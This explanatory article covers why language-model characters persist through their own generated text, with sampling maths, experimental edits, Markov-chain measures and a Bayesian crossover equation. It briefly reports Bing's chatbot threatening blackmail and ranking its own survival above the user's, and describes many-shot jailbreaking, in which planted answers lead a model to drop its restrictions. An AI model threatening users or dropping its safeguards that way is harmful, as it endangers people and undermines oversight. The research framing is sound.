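# Simulated characters that steer text generation toward their own continuation

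## How a language model writes a character, and how the character's words return as input

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks, as do services where users chat with an invented companion or a figure from fiction. In each product, the words belong to a speaker with recognisable traits, such as a patient helper or a ship's captain. The literature calls this speaker a character, a persona or a simulacrum.

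The network writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes part of its next input. A character's early lines therefore influence its later ones and can make more of the same character likely. This effect is called self-continuation. It does not imply a goal, though it can look purposeful. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) recounts that in early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced messages that threatened users with blackmail or declared love to them, and that one message reportedly put the chatbot's own survival before the user's. Such a character's persistence has two possible explanations. On the feedback explanation, the character persists only because output returns as input. On the goal explanation, the system selects the character's lines at least partly because they lead to the character's continuation. Telling the two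 apart requires knowing how the text is produced.

### From probabilities to text

In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a network takes the words "So long and thanks for" as input and predicts the next word. It gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The input text is called the context. Real systems work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words, while a twelve-word German title by Einstein takes 27 tokens.

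To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again on the longer text. The drawing is called sampling, and generation that uses its own output as input is called autoregressive. In the textbook's example, the program draws "all". The network then computes a new distribution for the next token, which gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Drawing "your" instead would have led to a different distribution. The basic procedure never removes a token after drawing it.

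The network supplies P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. This probability does not depend on where those tokens came from, so a line that an experimenter types into the character's turn has the same effect on what follows as the identical line generated by the network, provided the rest of the context is the same. Much of the experimental work on self-continuation relies on this, although inserting a line does not show how often the network would have produced it unaided.

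The draw also depends on a setting called temperature. The network first computes a score s(w) for each token w, and the program converts scores into probabilities by

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1 the network's own distribution stands. If the four words above were the only candidates, halving T would lift "all" from 0.44 to about 0.58 and cut "that" from 0.08 to about 0.02, while doubling T would bring them to roughly 0.35 and 0.15. A lecture, the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, illustrates other settings with the opening "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most probable token yields "the capital of France". Drawing from the full distribution yields, in the lecture's joke, "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling restricts the draw to the likeliest tokens up to a chosen share of the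 probability, here 90%, and gives a remark about stunning architecture. All this matters for characters because a low temperature makes the likeliest speaker's likeliest line come out nearly every time. A character that keeps returning may owe something to the sampling settings, and a fair comparison has to hold them fixed.

### Training on other people's text

The network gets its probabilities from pretraining, in which it predicts the next token across an enormous body of human-written text. Jurafsky and Martin explain this with a guessing game named after Claude Shannon. A player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, learns the true word whether the guess was right or wrong, and continues from the true word. In pretraining, a bad guess leads to an adjustment of the network's parameters, the numbers that training sets, but the guess itself never enters the context. During generation,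 nobody supplies the true word, so the sampled token enters the context instead, and later predictions build on it even if it was an odd choice.

During pretraining, the network's output does not affect the text it is given next, so this stage does not reward steering later text. It does reward continuing a text in the same manner. A surly man in a novel tends to be surly on the next page, and a network that predicts novels well must have learned this. Pretraining can therefore provide everything the feedback explanation requires, but little of what the goal explanation requires.

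A base model is a network that has only been through pretraining. It can already play an assistant to some extent. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the old method of giving the model a transcript between a user and a helpful "Assistant" and letting it complete the Assistant's next turn. One early prompt contained fourteen sample conversations. Developers now also use post-training, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and less harmful. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which human raters or a second model score replies that the network has generated. The consequences of output then begin to matter, at least within the scored text, so a goal of some kind is easier to imagine than it was in pretraining. The use of reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether any such goal concerns a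 character's continuation.

A post-trained model voices a default assistant character unless someone asks for another. A company can shape this character further with a system prompt, which is text that the service places before anything the user types. Jurafsky and Martin give a minimal example that tells the model it is a helpful and knowledgeable assistant and should answer concisely. If a user then asks for the capital of France, the network receives both the instruction and the question, but the user sees only the question. During a conversation, the context and the activations (the internal values that the network computes from the context) change, but the parameters do not. A character that emerges halfway through a chat therefore depends on that chat's text, and a new conversation starts without it unless a memory feature carries the text across.

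### One network, many characters

The best-known argument for distinguishing a language model from the characters it writes is *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Janus argued that a model like GPT-3 fits none of the types of advanced AI that earlier theorists had imagined: an agent with a built-in goal, a genie that follows orders, or an oracle that answers questions. In Scott Alexander's retelling on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the network relates to a text roughly as physics relates to events, by supplying the rule that leads from one state to the next. The same rule can continue a character who is fond of the user or a Darth Vader who promises to destroy the user, without the network itself having either attitude.

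A language model is a "simulator" in the sense that it moves a text forward. The network need not contain a replica of the world, or a small person whose life it plays out step by step. The idea explains rather little without predictions that could fail, because any output can be described afterward as what some character would have said.

Shanahan and his co-authors first compare a language model to an actor playing a part, but they drop the comparison because an actor studies the role beforehand, while a language model commits to no role in advance. They find improvised theatre a closer comparison. At any moment many characters are compatible with the text so far, and each new line makes some of them less plausible. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to have thought of an object. Unless it has written the object down somewhere, it hasn't chosen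 one and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. When the human gives up and the chatbot names an object, the human can regenerate that reply and will sometimes get a different object that fits every answer equally well, whereas a player who had chosen an object at the start would have only that one to name.

The context determines a belief over characters, which is the probability that the network's predictions implicitly give each possible speaker. These probabilities need not exist as a list anywhere inside the network, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether they do. In the game, a "no" to "is it alive?" rules out every animal at once, whereas a rude remark in a conversation only makes a polite speaker less probable, since polite people are sometimes rude. The mixture of possible speakers usually narrows gradually, and later text can widen it again.

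It is unclear how well the picture holds after post-training. Shanahan and his co-authors restrict their account to base models and say that the line between network and character may start to break down after fine-tuning. Astral Codex Ten makes the stronger claim that a model trained in this way still simulates, but only ever simulates one character, the assistant. The Bing episode makes that claim hard to accept as stated. Post-training seems to make the default assistant much more probable than other characters without removing them.

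### What a first line does

Suppose a base model receives the opening of a scene in which a passenger on a broken-down ferry asks the engineer how long the repair will take. Nothing yet indicates the engineer's temper. Suppose also that the model's predictions amount to an even mixture of a surly engineer, who answers rudely 80% of the time, and a courteous one, who does so 5% of the time. The chance of a rude first reply is then 42.5%.

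The program samples a line, and the engineer says, "Longer if you stand there." The passenger apologises and asks where he might wait. The engineer's rude line is now in the context, and a surly man is far more likely to have spoken it, so the mixture moves to about 94% surly. The chance that his second reply is rude rises to about 76%. The program samples a rude one, "Car deck. It's cold, you'll like it." A gracious third line would now need some explanation in the story, so the network gives it a lower probability.

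The passenger did nothing to provoke this. If the first draw had produced a courteous reply, the chance of rudeness in the second would have dropped to about 18%. A single random draw largely determined the engineer's character, and his own words then kept him that way. He may even announce that he intends to stay exactly as he is, as a surly man might well do, but the calculation includes no term for what he wants. Deleting his first line and sampling again would start from the original mixture.

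These numbers are invented. Measurements on real networks show a similar loop, though mostly in tasks not designed to study characters. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. Even when the record had no mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, which the length of the context can explain. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted mistakes grew. Larger models were no less prone to this further drop, but models that write out their reasoning before they answer largely avoided it.

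*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) attributes the build-up of false statements within a single response to the same cause, and calls it "a property of decoding not training", where decoding means drawing and appending tokens. Decoding does create the loop, but training clearly affects how a network responds to the returned text. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a "yes" or a "no" into the model's own previous turn, in reply to a question such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked something else about chess. Across 22 models, that one token changed the probability of a second "yes" by between 6 and 22 percentage points on average, and by 71 in one very small model. In the base version of Mistral-7B, a first "yes" pulled the second answer towards "yes" in 93% of question pairs, compared with 48% after training on instructions and replies.

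A pull towards "no" need not mean inconsistency, because someone who calls chess a sport may well deny that it is mainly a hobby. But in another of Armstrong's models, with the same questions, the share of pairs with a pull towards "yes" rose from 12% to 81% when the system prompt asked for a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. Earlier text does not always make later text resemble it, so the effect has to be tested for each model and prompt.

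### The order of the investigation

The first step in testing a model for self-continuation is to compare how often the text stays in character when the character's earlier lines are present with how often it does when they are missing or replaced. A higher rate with the lines present proves little by itself, because those lines are also evidence about the speaker. A reader of the ferry scene would likewise expect more rudeness after the first rude reply. The next step is to calculate how large an increase that evidence alone would produce, since only an increase beyond that amount needs another explanation.

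In long conversations, the character may also be an attractor, a region of behaviour that conversations reach from many starting points and return to after a disturbance. An attractor can look like determination without involving a goal. A test for goals needs a situation where staying in character and keeping the character going require different lines. If one more insult would make the passenger leave and end the scene, the feedback explanation predicts that the engineer will deliver it, while the goal explanation predicts that he won't, at least if the network can foresee the passenger leaving.

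Intervention comes last because the right remedy depends on what is causing the character to appear. If the cause is only the accumulated text, removing the character's lines should be enough. If the character comes back in a fresh conversation with a neutral opening, the cause is in the system prompt or the parameters, and editing the transcript won't remove it.

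## Measuring whether a character's own lines keep it going

If the ferry engineer is still rude at turn ten, he might have been so whatever he had said before. To find out, an investigator takes two versions of one transcript, identical except that neutral lines replace the character's earlier ones in the second. The investigator has the network write the next reply many times from each version and counts how often it is in character. Self-continuation at turn t is the difference:

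S = P(in character at turn t | earlier lines kept) − P(in character at turn t | earlier lines replaced)

If S is 0.2, the earlier lines raised the chance of an in-character reply by 20 percentage points. S can also be negative, as in some of Armstrong's question pairs, where an early "yes" made a later "yes" less likely. Each value of S applies to one model at one turn of one transcript, so a general claim about the model needs many transcripts.

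### Separating the lines from the instruction and the user

A character can also keep going because the system prompt still asks for it or because the user plays along. A passenger who keeps apologising to the engineer writes the sort of thing people write to surly men, and the network's input includes his apologies as well as the engineer's insults. Four versions of the transcript help to separate these causes.

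- **Keep** leaves the transcript as it is, with the instruction, the user's lines and the character's lines all present.
- **Delete** removes every earlier turn by both speakers. Any character that remains comes from the system prompt, the latest question or the model's parameters. Deleting only the engineer's lines would leave the passenger talking to himself for several turns, and such an odd text might change the reply for reasons of its own.
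- **Replace** avoids that oddity by putting a neutral line wherever the engineer spoke. The instruction and the passenger's lines stay in force, so the drop from the kept version is S.
- **Assign** keeps the engineer's words but gives them to someone else, such as the ship's mate. If the engineer's next reply is less rude than in the kept version, it mattered that the earlier lines were his own.

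Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced lines in this way in conversations where a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece. They replayed the user's messages, changed each of the model's earlier replies to "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the edit also shortens the context, which might have raised scores by itself, they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply in 264 of the conversations. Scores on those conversations rose by 0.068 with the repeated word and 0.069 with the single word. These are task scores, and a character may respond differently, but a study of characters needs the same control for length.

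They also replaced one reply at a time, which could help find the line that establishes a character. Among 237 conversations that had gone wrong, 63.7% improved after at least one such replacement. This figure somewhat overstates the benefit, because conversations chosen for having failed have more room to improve than to get worse, and they tried about six replacements in each.

Even neutral lines suggest a character. Ten replies of "Acknowledged" suggest a curt man, which could make the engineer ruder in the replaced version and so shrink S. Trying several sets of neutral lines is therefore safer. One option is to replace each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, as *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) did with real chat logs. A summary keeps most of a reply's information but little of its manner. With summaries in the context, the median new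 reply was about 25% shorter, apparently because long replies had encouraged more long replies. The quality of the new replies often matched or exceeded that of replies written from the full history.

In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) tested something close to the assign edit. They had one model play a client with a described personality and another play an adviser. Some conversations used standard role labels in the models' input, while others marked each line as the model's own or its partner's. With the clearer labels, the client's answers about its worries and emotions stayed closer to those it had given before the conversation began. Human annotators found a model slipping into its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations with standard labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the clearer ones. Marking whose line is whose evidently matters, but the new labels changed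 how both the model's own lines and its partner's were marked, so the experiment can't show whether the client's own lines influenced it more or the adviser's influenced it less.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a system prompt describes the engineer as tired and short-tempered. After ten turns the passenger asks where to find a blanket, and the investigator samples 200 replies from each version.

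| Version | What the network reads before the last question | Rude replies (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | System prompt, passenger's lines, engineer's lines | 78% |
| Assign | The same words, with the mate speaking the engineer's lines | 60% |
| Replace | System prompt, passenger's lines, neutral lines from the engineer | 52% |
| Delete | System prompt only | 30% |

S is 78 − 52, or 26 percentage points. Of these points, 18 disappear when the mate speaks the lines. The passenger's side of the conversation accounts for most of the 22 points between the deleted and replaced versions, though having any conversation may contribute. An investigator who compared only the kept and deleted versions would have found a difference of 48 points and attributed the passenger's share to the engineer.

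With 200 replies per version, the margin of error on S is about 9 points either way, so the 8-point difference between assign and replace could be chance. Sampling more replies would narrow the margin for this transcript, but it wouldn't show whether other transcripts give similar results.

Differences in probability also shrink near 0% and 100%. Suppose a stronger system prompt lifted the kept version to 98% and the replaced version to 95%. S would fall to 3 points, although the engineer's lines would still have cut courteous replies from 5% to 2%. In log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), his lines add 0.95 in this case and 1.19 in the original one, so the two effects are fairly similar. It makes sense to report both probabilities and log odds.

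The passenger apologised because the engineer was rude. If the apologies then made more rudeness likely, the engineer's lines had an indirect effect through them, but replaying the recorded messages attributes that effect to the passenger. Li and colleagues state that their estimates exclude such effects. Including them would require rerunning the conversation from an early neutral line, with a simulated passenger who can react to it.

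### Scoring the replies

All this requires a way to tell a rude reply from a courteous one. The most direct method, which needs no sampling, is to write one reply of each kind and read off the probability that the network gives each, much as Armstrong did with "yes" and "no". These probabilities are exact, but they apply only to those two wordings. A network might give "Find it yourself" a low probability only because it gives a different insult a higher one. The two replies should also match in length, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so longer replies tend to get lower probabilities.

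Questionnaire scores are easy to compare, but they can change greatly with the way an investigator asks. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) interviewed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients in *When AI Takes the Couch*, then gave them the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21. The average score was 13.1 after warm interviews, which counts as moderate anxiety in a human, and 0.04 after neutral ones. Yet the models described their training and constraints at least as often in the neutral interviews, which the scores alone would not have shown. In an earlier trial, one ChatGPT setting scored 12 when the questions came one at a time and 0 when they came all at once. The answers also enter the context and can affect later turns, so the questionnaire belongs in a separate copy of the conversation.

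A judge model can read free text and decide whether it is in character, but it may score vocabulary instead. In another experiment, Khadangi and colleagues forbade the models to mention training, developers and related matters. Explicit training language fell from 17.1% of answers to 1.1%, but themes of shame and punishment remained about as common, going from 42.3% to 44.0%. A judge that looked for the technical words would have scored the character as nearly gone.

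Judge models also raise false alarms. Under the clearer labels, where Luo and Laban's annotators found no role slips, a judge model flagged 3% to 24% of conversations. That judge read each conversation whole, which would be particularly risky when measuring S. A judge that has just read nine insults may call a neutral tenth line rude, and it could make this mistake only in the kept version. The judge should therefore see only the last reply, without knowing which version produced it. A model also should not judge text it takes to be its own, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

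Researchers with access to a network's internals can score replies using activations instead. They average the activations over in-character replies and subtract the average over out-of-character replies, which gives a direction. A new reply's score is its position along that direction. However, the network also processes the character's earlier lines, so the activations may reflect those lines even when the reply itself is out of character.

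### Resetting the conversation after every question

The therapy interviews provide a test of the delete edit on a character that real products voice. In them, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini described their training as a harsh upbringing and replacement as a lasting threat. Khadangi and colleagues asked whether such a client character develops as each answer supplies material for the next.

The researchers ran 200 interviews across five versions of the three products, with the products' memory features switched off. Some interviews used a therapy setting and others an ordinary autobiographical one, and the interviewer was either warm or neutral. Each interview had eleven open questions, about topics such as fears, failures and an inner critic, and two unrelated tasks. Half the interviews were continuous conversations. In the other half, the researchers asked each question in a new conversation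 that contained only the setup message. They then marked each answer, without knowing which condition it came from, for eleven themes, including punishment, replaceability and worth that depends on being useful.

History made little difference to the total number of themes. The pooled effect was g = 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41), where g is the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The interval rules out a large effect on the total but not a modest one. Both groups averaged 2.33 themes in the first answer. They were expected to match, because neither had any history yet, but the average of 2.33 means the character was there before it had said anything.

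After that the groups diverged. The number of themes rose by 0.044 per question in the continuous interviews and fell by 0.037 per question in the reset ones. The fall must reflect the order of the questions, because each reset conversation started with no history. The gap between the two trends was 0.081 themes per question (interval 0.044 to 0.118), or about 0.7 themes between the first question and the tenth. A session total dilutes a growing effect like this because it includes early answers with little history behind them.

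The paper also cites the eleventh question, where reset interviews produced only 75% as many themes as continuous ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was about which themes had been repeating in the earlier conversation, and the reset interviews had no earlier conversation.

The pooled figure averages over large differences between products. When each version was analyzed separately, only the fast version of Grok showed a clear effect of history, and the data for the others are compatible with no effect. Each version had just 20 interviews per condition.

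So the conversation history amplified an existing pattern. The interviewer asked the same questions whatever the model answered, so a user playing along can't explain the growth, and the model's own answers are the most likely cause. The source of the initial pattern is less clear. Khadangi and colleagues favour a stable tendency in the models, and they found the same themes when a performance review replaced therapy. But the review used many of the same questions, including the one about a recurring fear, and every reset conversation repeated the setup message. Both could draw out such answers even from models without much of a standing tendency to give them.

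### Counting runs of the same behaviour

Persistence can also be measured in unedited conversations, though the cause is then harder to establish. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) modelled conversations as Markov chains, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. Each state was whether a reply showed a particular behaviour. They studied refusal, sycophancy (deferring to the user's opinion or self-doubt) and hallucination, which here meant any wrong answer. These behaviours are narrower than characters, but each is a recognisable trait that may carry over to the next turn.

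Their measure is the trace of the chain's transition matrix, which is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state:

trace = P(present | present) + P(absent | absent) = 1 + [P(present | present) − P(present | absent)]

The part in brackets has the same form as S. It is the difference between the behaviour's probability on turns that follow an instance of it and its probability on turns that don't. A trace of 1 means no carryover.

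The researchers generated 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of three open models and six question sets. The average trace was 1.31. Refusal carried over most, with traces of 1.57 and 1.59 on its two question sets. On the second set, models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and about 30% of the time after an answer. Hallucination had traces of only 1.12 and 1.13. The researchers also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on hallucination and sycophancy, and found traces between 0.99 and 1.40. They labeled replies by key phrases, and a manual check of 900 replies found that 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

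These traces overstate the effect of the models' own replies. The researchers had ordered the questions so that similar ones were next to each other. Dangerous questions would then come in runs, so even a model with no memory would refuse in runs. When they shuffled the questions, the average trace dropped to 1.06. They interpret this as carryover dissolving when a conversation lacks a coherent topic, but the same drop would be expected if the similarity of the questions had produced most of the effect.

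A further test on Llama-3.1-8B helps decide between these readings by comparing replies to the same question when the preceding reply had shown the behaviour and when it had not. The two probabilities of staying in the same state now added up to between 1.03 and 1.20, with sums of 1.17 and 1.05 for the two refusal sets. A sum of 1 would mean no carryover, so these results suggest a carryover of perhaps 3 to 20 percentage points, and for refusal much less than the headline figures. The comparison is rough because it used one model and a small pool of questions. It is also weaker evidence than an edit would give, because the earlier questions could still differ between the conversations compared.

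In the other half of the paper, the researchers compared activations at the start of replies that showed each behaviour with those at the start of replies that didn't. They averaged each group and measured the angle between the two averages. The angles were 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). The paper describes this as a geometric trap that makes it hard for a model to leave its current state.

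The shuffled conversations are evidence against a strong reading of that phrase. Their angles stayed about the same while the carryover mostly disappeared, so a wide angle evidently isn't enough to keep a model in a behaviour. It may only indicate that the network separates refusing from answering more sharply than wrong answers from right ones. The 18 points also cluster by behaviour, so much of the correlation may come from differences between the three behaviours. Simhi and colleagues say they have not demonstrated causation.

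In a Markov chain with a memory of one turn, a reply's influence also fades quickly. It is multiplied by (trace − 1) at every turn, so with a trace of 1.31, a difference of 31 points after one turn falls to 3 points after three. The influence seems to fade more slowly in real conversations. Simhi and colleagues found that behaviour two and three turns earlier still made some difference, even when the replies since then had been the same. A run of consistent lines therefore affects the next reply more than the last line alone would.

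## Calculating how fast evidence about the speaker builds up

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives how much of S should be due to evidence about the speaker. Real networks update more slowly than this calculation implies.

### Updating the odds of two characters

Let c stand for the surly engineer, c′ for the courteous one and x for the lines so far. Bayes' rule, written with odds, is

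P(c | x) / P(c′ | x) = [P(c) / P(c′)] × [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

On the right, the prior odds are the odds before any lines are spoken, and the likelihood ratio compares how probable the lines are from each man. In the ferry scene, one man is rude 80% of the time and the other 5%, so a rude line has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16. A courteous line has a ratio of 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

Now suppose the prior probability of the surly engineer is only 2%, as it might be in a model whose post-training favours politeness. One rude line raises the probability to 25%, two to 84% and three to 99%.

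Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds that the speaker is the surly engineer start at ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89. Each rude line adds 2.77, each courteous line subtracts 1.56, and the two characters are equally likely when the total reaches zero. The surly engineer is sometimes polite, so his lines add 1.91 on average. If he were rude 30% of the time and the courteous engineer 20%, his average line would add only 0.028, and the total would take about 140 lines to reach zero from the same starting point.

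In the original example, a belief of P(c | x) gives a 0.05 + 0.75 × P(c | x) chance of a rude reply. A belief of 84% therefore gives a 68% chance, and no amount of evidence can push that chance above 80%.

Nobody knows the likelihoods for real characters in advance, but anyone with access to token probabilities can measure them by computing a line's log probability under a prompt for each of two characters and subtracting one from the other. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence news summaries as 22 different characters, and G. compared each text's probability under its own character's prompt with its probability under the default assistant. The difference was large for the pirate and the dragon and close to zero for the librarian and the professor. One sentence of pirate talk is therefore strong evidence against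 the default assistant, while even a long passage from the professor may change the odds only slightly.

An investigator who lacks token probabilities can ask a judge model for estimates, but the wording of the request affects the answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which applies Bayes' rule to forecasting questions, converts two scores from 0 to 10, one for each possible outcome, into a likelihood ratio. Asking a model for the log ratio directly gave inflated values that often had the wrong sign.

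It also helps to separate the prior from the evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) subtracts a model's initial log odds from its later ones to measure how far the evidence moved the model, regardless of its starting point. The model that responded most to evidence also had the worst Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts, so a strong response isn't necessarily a correct one.

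### Why later lines should count for less

Multiplying the ratios line by line assumes that the lines are independent once the character is fixed, which is rarely true of lines from one scene. Suppose that one courteous engineer in twenty is having a bad day and will be rude 80% of the time until the ferry moves. The first rude line then has a likelihood ratio of about 9 instead of 16, because a bad day could explain it. The second only doubles the odds, and the third raises them by 7%. The combined ratio never exceeds 20, however many insults follow, because the one courteous engineer in twenty who is having a bad day sounds the same as a surly one. Treating three rude lines as independent would have given a ratio of 4,096.

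*Agentic Forecasting* also warns that multiplying the likelihoods of observations that depend on each other counts some of the evidence more than once. The simplest Bayesian accounts of language models ignore this. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) treats learning from examples in a prompt as a series of updates over possible tasks, and assumes for simplicity that all the updates are identical. In this model, belief eventually settles entirely on the task that makes the examples most probable. By the same reasoning, belief about the speaker can settle almost entirely on the best available character, even if that character fits rather badly.

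Real networks seem to discount repetition. As a prompt fills with similar examples, the network's prediction error on the next one falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, derive their discount from this regularity. If the reducible part of the error on example n is A/n^α, the sum over N examples is approximately

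A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A/(1 − α)] × N^(1−α)

They let the total evidence grow in the same way, in proportion to N^(1−α) instead of N. This describes how networks behave, but it doesn't show that networks discount the evidence by the right amount, which depends on how much the lines in a particular conversation overlap.

### An equation with a crossover

The resulting equation gives the log odds of a character against everything else:

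log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

- N is the number of lines in the context that fit the character.
- b is the log odds before any of those lines, so it represents the prior.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of the first line.
- α (alpha) is the discount. At 0 every line counts equally, and closer to 1 the later lines count for very little.
- m is the strength of steering. To steer a network, an experimenter adds a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. A negative m pushes away from the character.
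- a is the change in log odds that one unit of steering produces.

The probability of the character is 1/(1 + exp(−log odds)). An intermediate formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make supporting lines lower the probability, so the equation above is the right starting point for repeating the work. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that adds a lowest and a highest rate of the behaviour, much like the engineer's 5% and 80%.

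The crossover N* is the number of lines at which the log odds reach zero and the character becomes as likely as not:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If a·m + b is already positive, the character is ahead from the start and there is no crossover.

This example uses a prior of 2%, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence grows with the square root of N. The first line multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and is therefore much weaker evidence than one of the engineer's insults.

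| Fitting lines | No discount | Discount (α = 0.5) | Discount and a steering push of +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 75% | 16% | 34% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 50% | 73% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 92% | 97% |

The crossover comes after about 4 lines without the discount and after 15 with it. With the discount, a steering push of +1 (a·m = 1) brings the crossover forward to about 8 lines, and a push of −1 would delay it to about 24.

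In the discounted column, the first line adds 1 to the log odds and the fortieth adds only 0.08. The probability still climbs from 16% to 92% between lines 5 and 40, because a given change in log odds changes the probability most when it is near 50%. A conversation can therefore appear to switch suddenly to a character, even though no single line was decisive and the equation has no threshold.

The crossover is very sensitive to the parameters. With the other parameters unchanged, a prior of 10% puts it at about 5 lines, and a prior of 0.1% puts it at about 48. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.7 moves it from 15 lines to about 93. An investigator who estimates the discount from a short conversation and extrapolates to a long one can therefore be badly wrong.

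### Testing the equation with questionnaires

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five characters, each defined by one trait or belief: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each character, they used 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that fitted the character was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest.

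The researchers put up to 128 questions in the context, each followed by an assistant answer that fitted the character. They then asked another question and measured the probability of the fitting answer, which they treated as the belief itself. The design follows earlier work on many-shot jailbreaking, in which long runs of planted answers lead a model to drop its usual restrictions. The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B as checks, all in instruction-tuned versions.

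For each model and character, the researchers fitted four numbers (a, b, γ and α) to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths. They repeatedly left out a few neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing values. In Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 on average. For the crossover, the correlation was 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

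These figures are impressive for such a short equation, but slightly less than they seem, because every curve rises from a low probability to a high one and even a mediocre formula of that shape would correlate well. The held-out data also included only new steering strengths, with characters and context lengths already used in the fit. The test therefore supports the claim that steering and context add up in log odds, but it doesn't show that a curve fitted to ten lines will predict the hundredth, or that one character's parameters apply to another.

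The equation also describes steering only within limits. When steering was strong enough in either direction, answers moved towards 50/50, even after many examples. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The results may not carry over to larger models or to ordinary conversation. The three main models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Bigelow and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 and again found a correlation of 0.98, but that model began to match a character after only a few examples. A larger γ, a smaller α or a weaker prior against the character could each produce an earlier crossover, so the crossover's position alone isn't enough to identify the cause. None of the tests involved the models behind current commercial chatbots.

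The equation also fits averages over 100 random sets of examples. The average would rise smoothly even if every conversation switched abruptly, as long as the switches came at different points, so a single odd transcript may not follow the curve.

A choice between "yes" and "no" leaves out most of what a character can do in free text, where there are many possible speakers. The equation compares one character with everything else combined, but using the default assistant as the alternative may often be reasonable. In another part of his study, G. had the model adopt a character and judge whether it had written a given text. For distinctive characters such as the pirate, the best predictor of the answer was generally how uncertain the model was about the text's next words when playing that character, compared with when acting as the default assistant. G. also tried 22 other characters in the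 assistant's place. The assistant ranked among the best three comparisons for seven of the eight most distinctive characters, but it was a poor comparison for characters similar to it, ranking between 15th and 22nd of 23.

Finally, the experimenters supplied all the answers, and all of them matched the character. In a real conversation the network samples its own lines, some of which will not match, and whether lines it sampled itself should count as evidence is a separate question. Supplied lines still provide a baseline. An investigator can insert 0, 1, 2, 4 and more matching lines into otherwise identical contexts and estimate b, γ and α for the model under study. If the fitted curve rose from 2% with no lines to 16% with five, as in the table, an S of about 14 percentage points after five lines would need no further explanation.

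### Looking for the belief inside the network

The equation describes behaviour and could hold even if nothing inside the network corresponded to a belief. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for something that did in small networks they had trained. In one experiment, each training sequence was a series of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the network had to predict the next roll. Because the researchers knew each die's bias, they could calculate the exact probability that it was the one being rolled, and update that probability after every roll.

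For each of the three dice, the researchers averaged the network's activations late in a sequence to get a direction they call a task vector. Earlier in the sequence, the activations were close to a weighted average of the three vectors, and the weights closely matched the exact probabilities. When the researchers substituted their own weights, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice, so the weights had a causal role. Training to predict the next token can evidently produce something very close to a Bayesian belief, at least in a small artificial setting.

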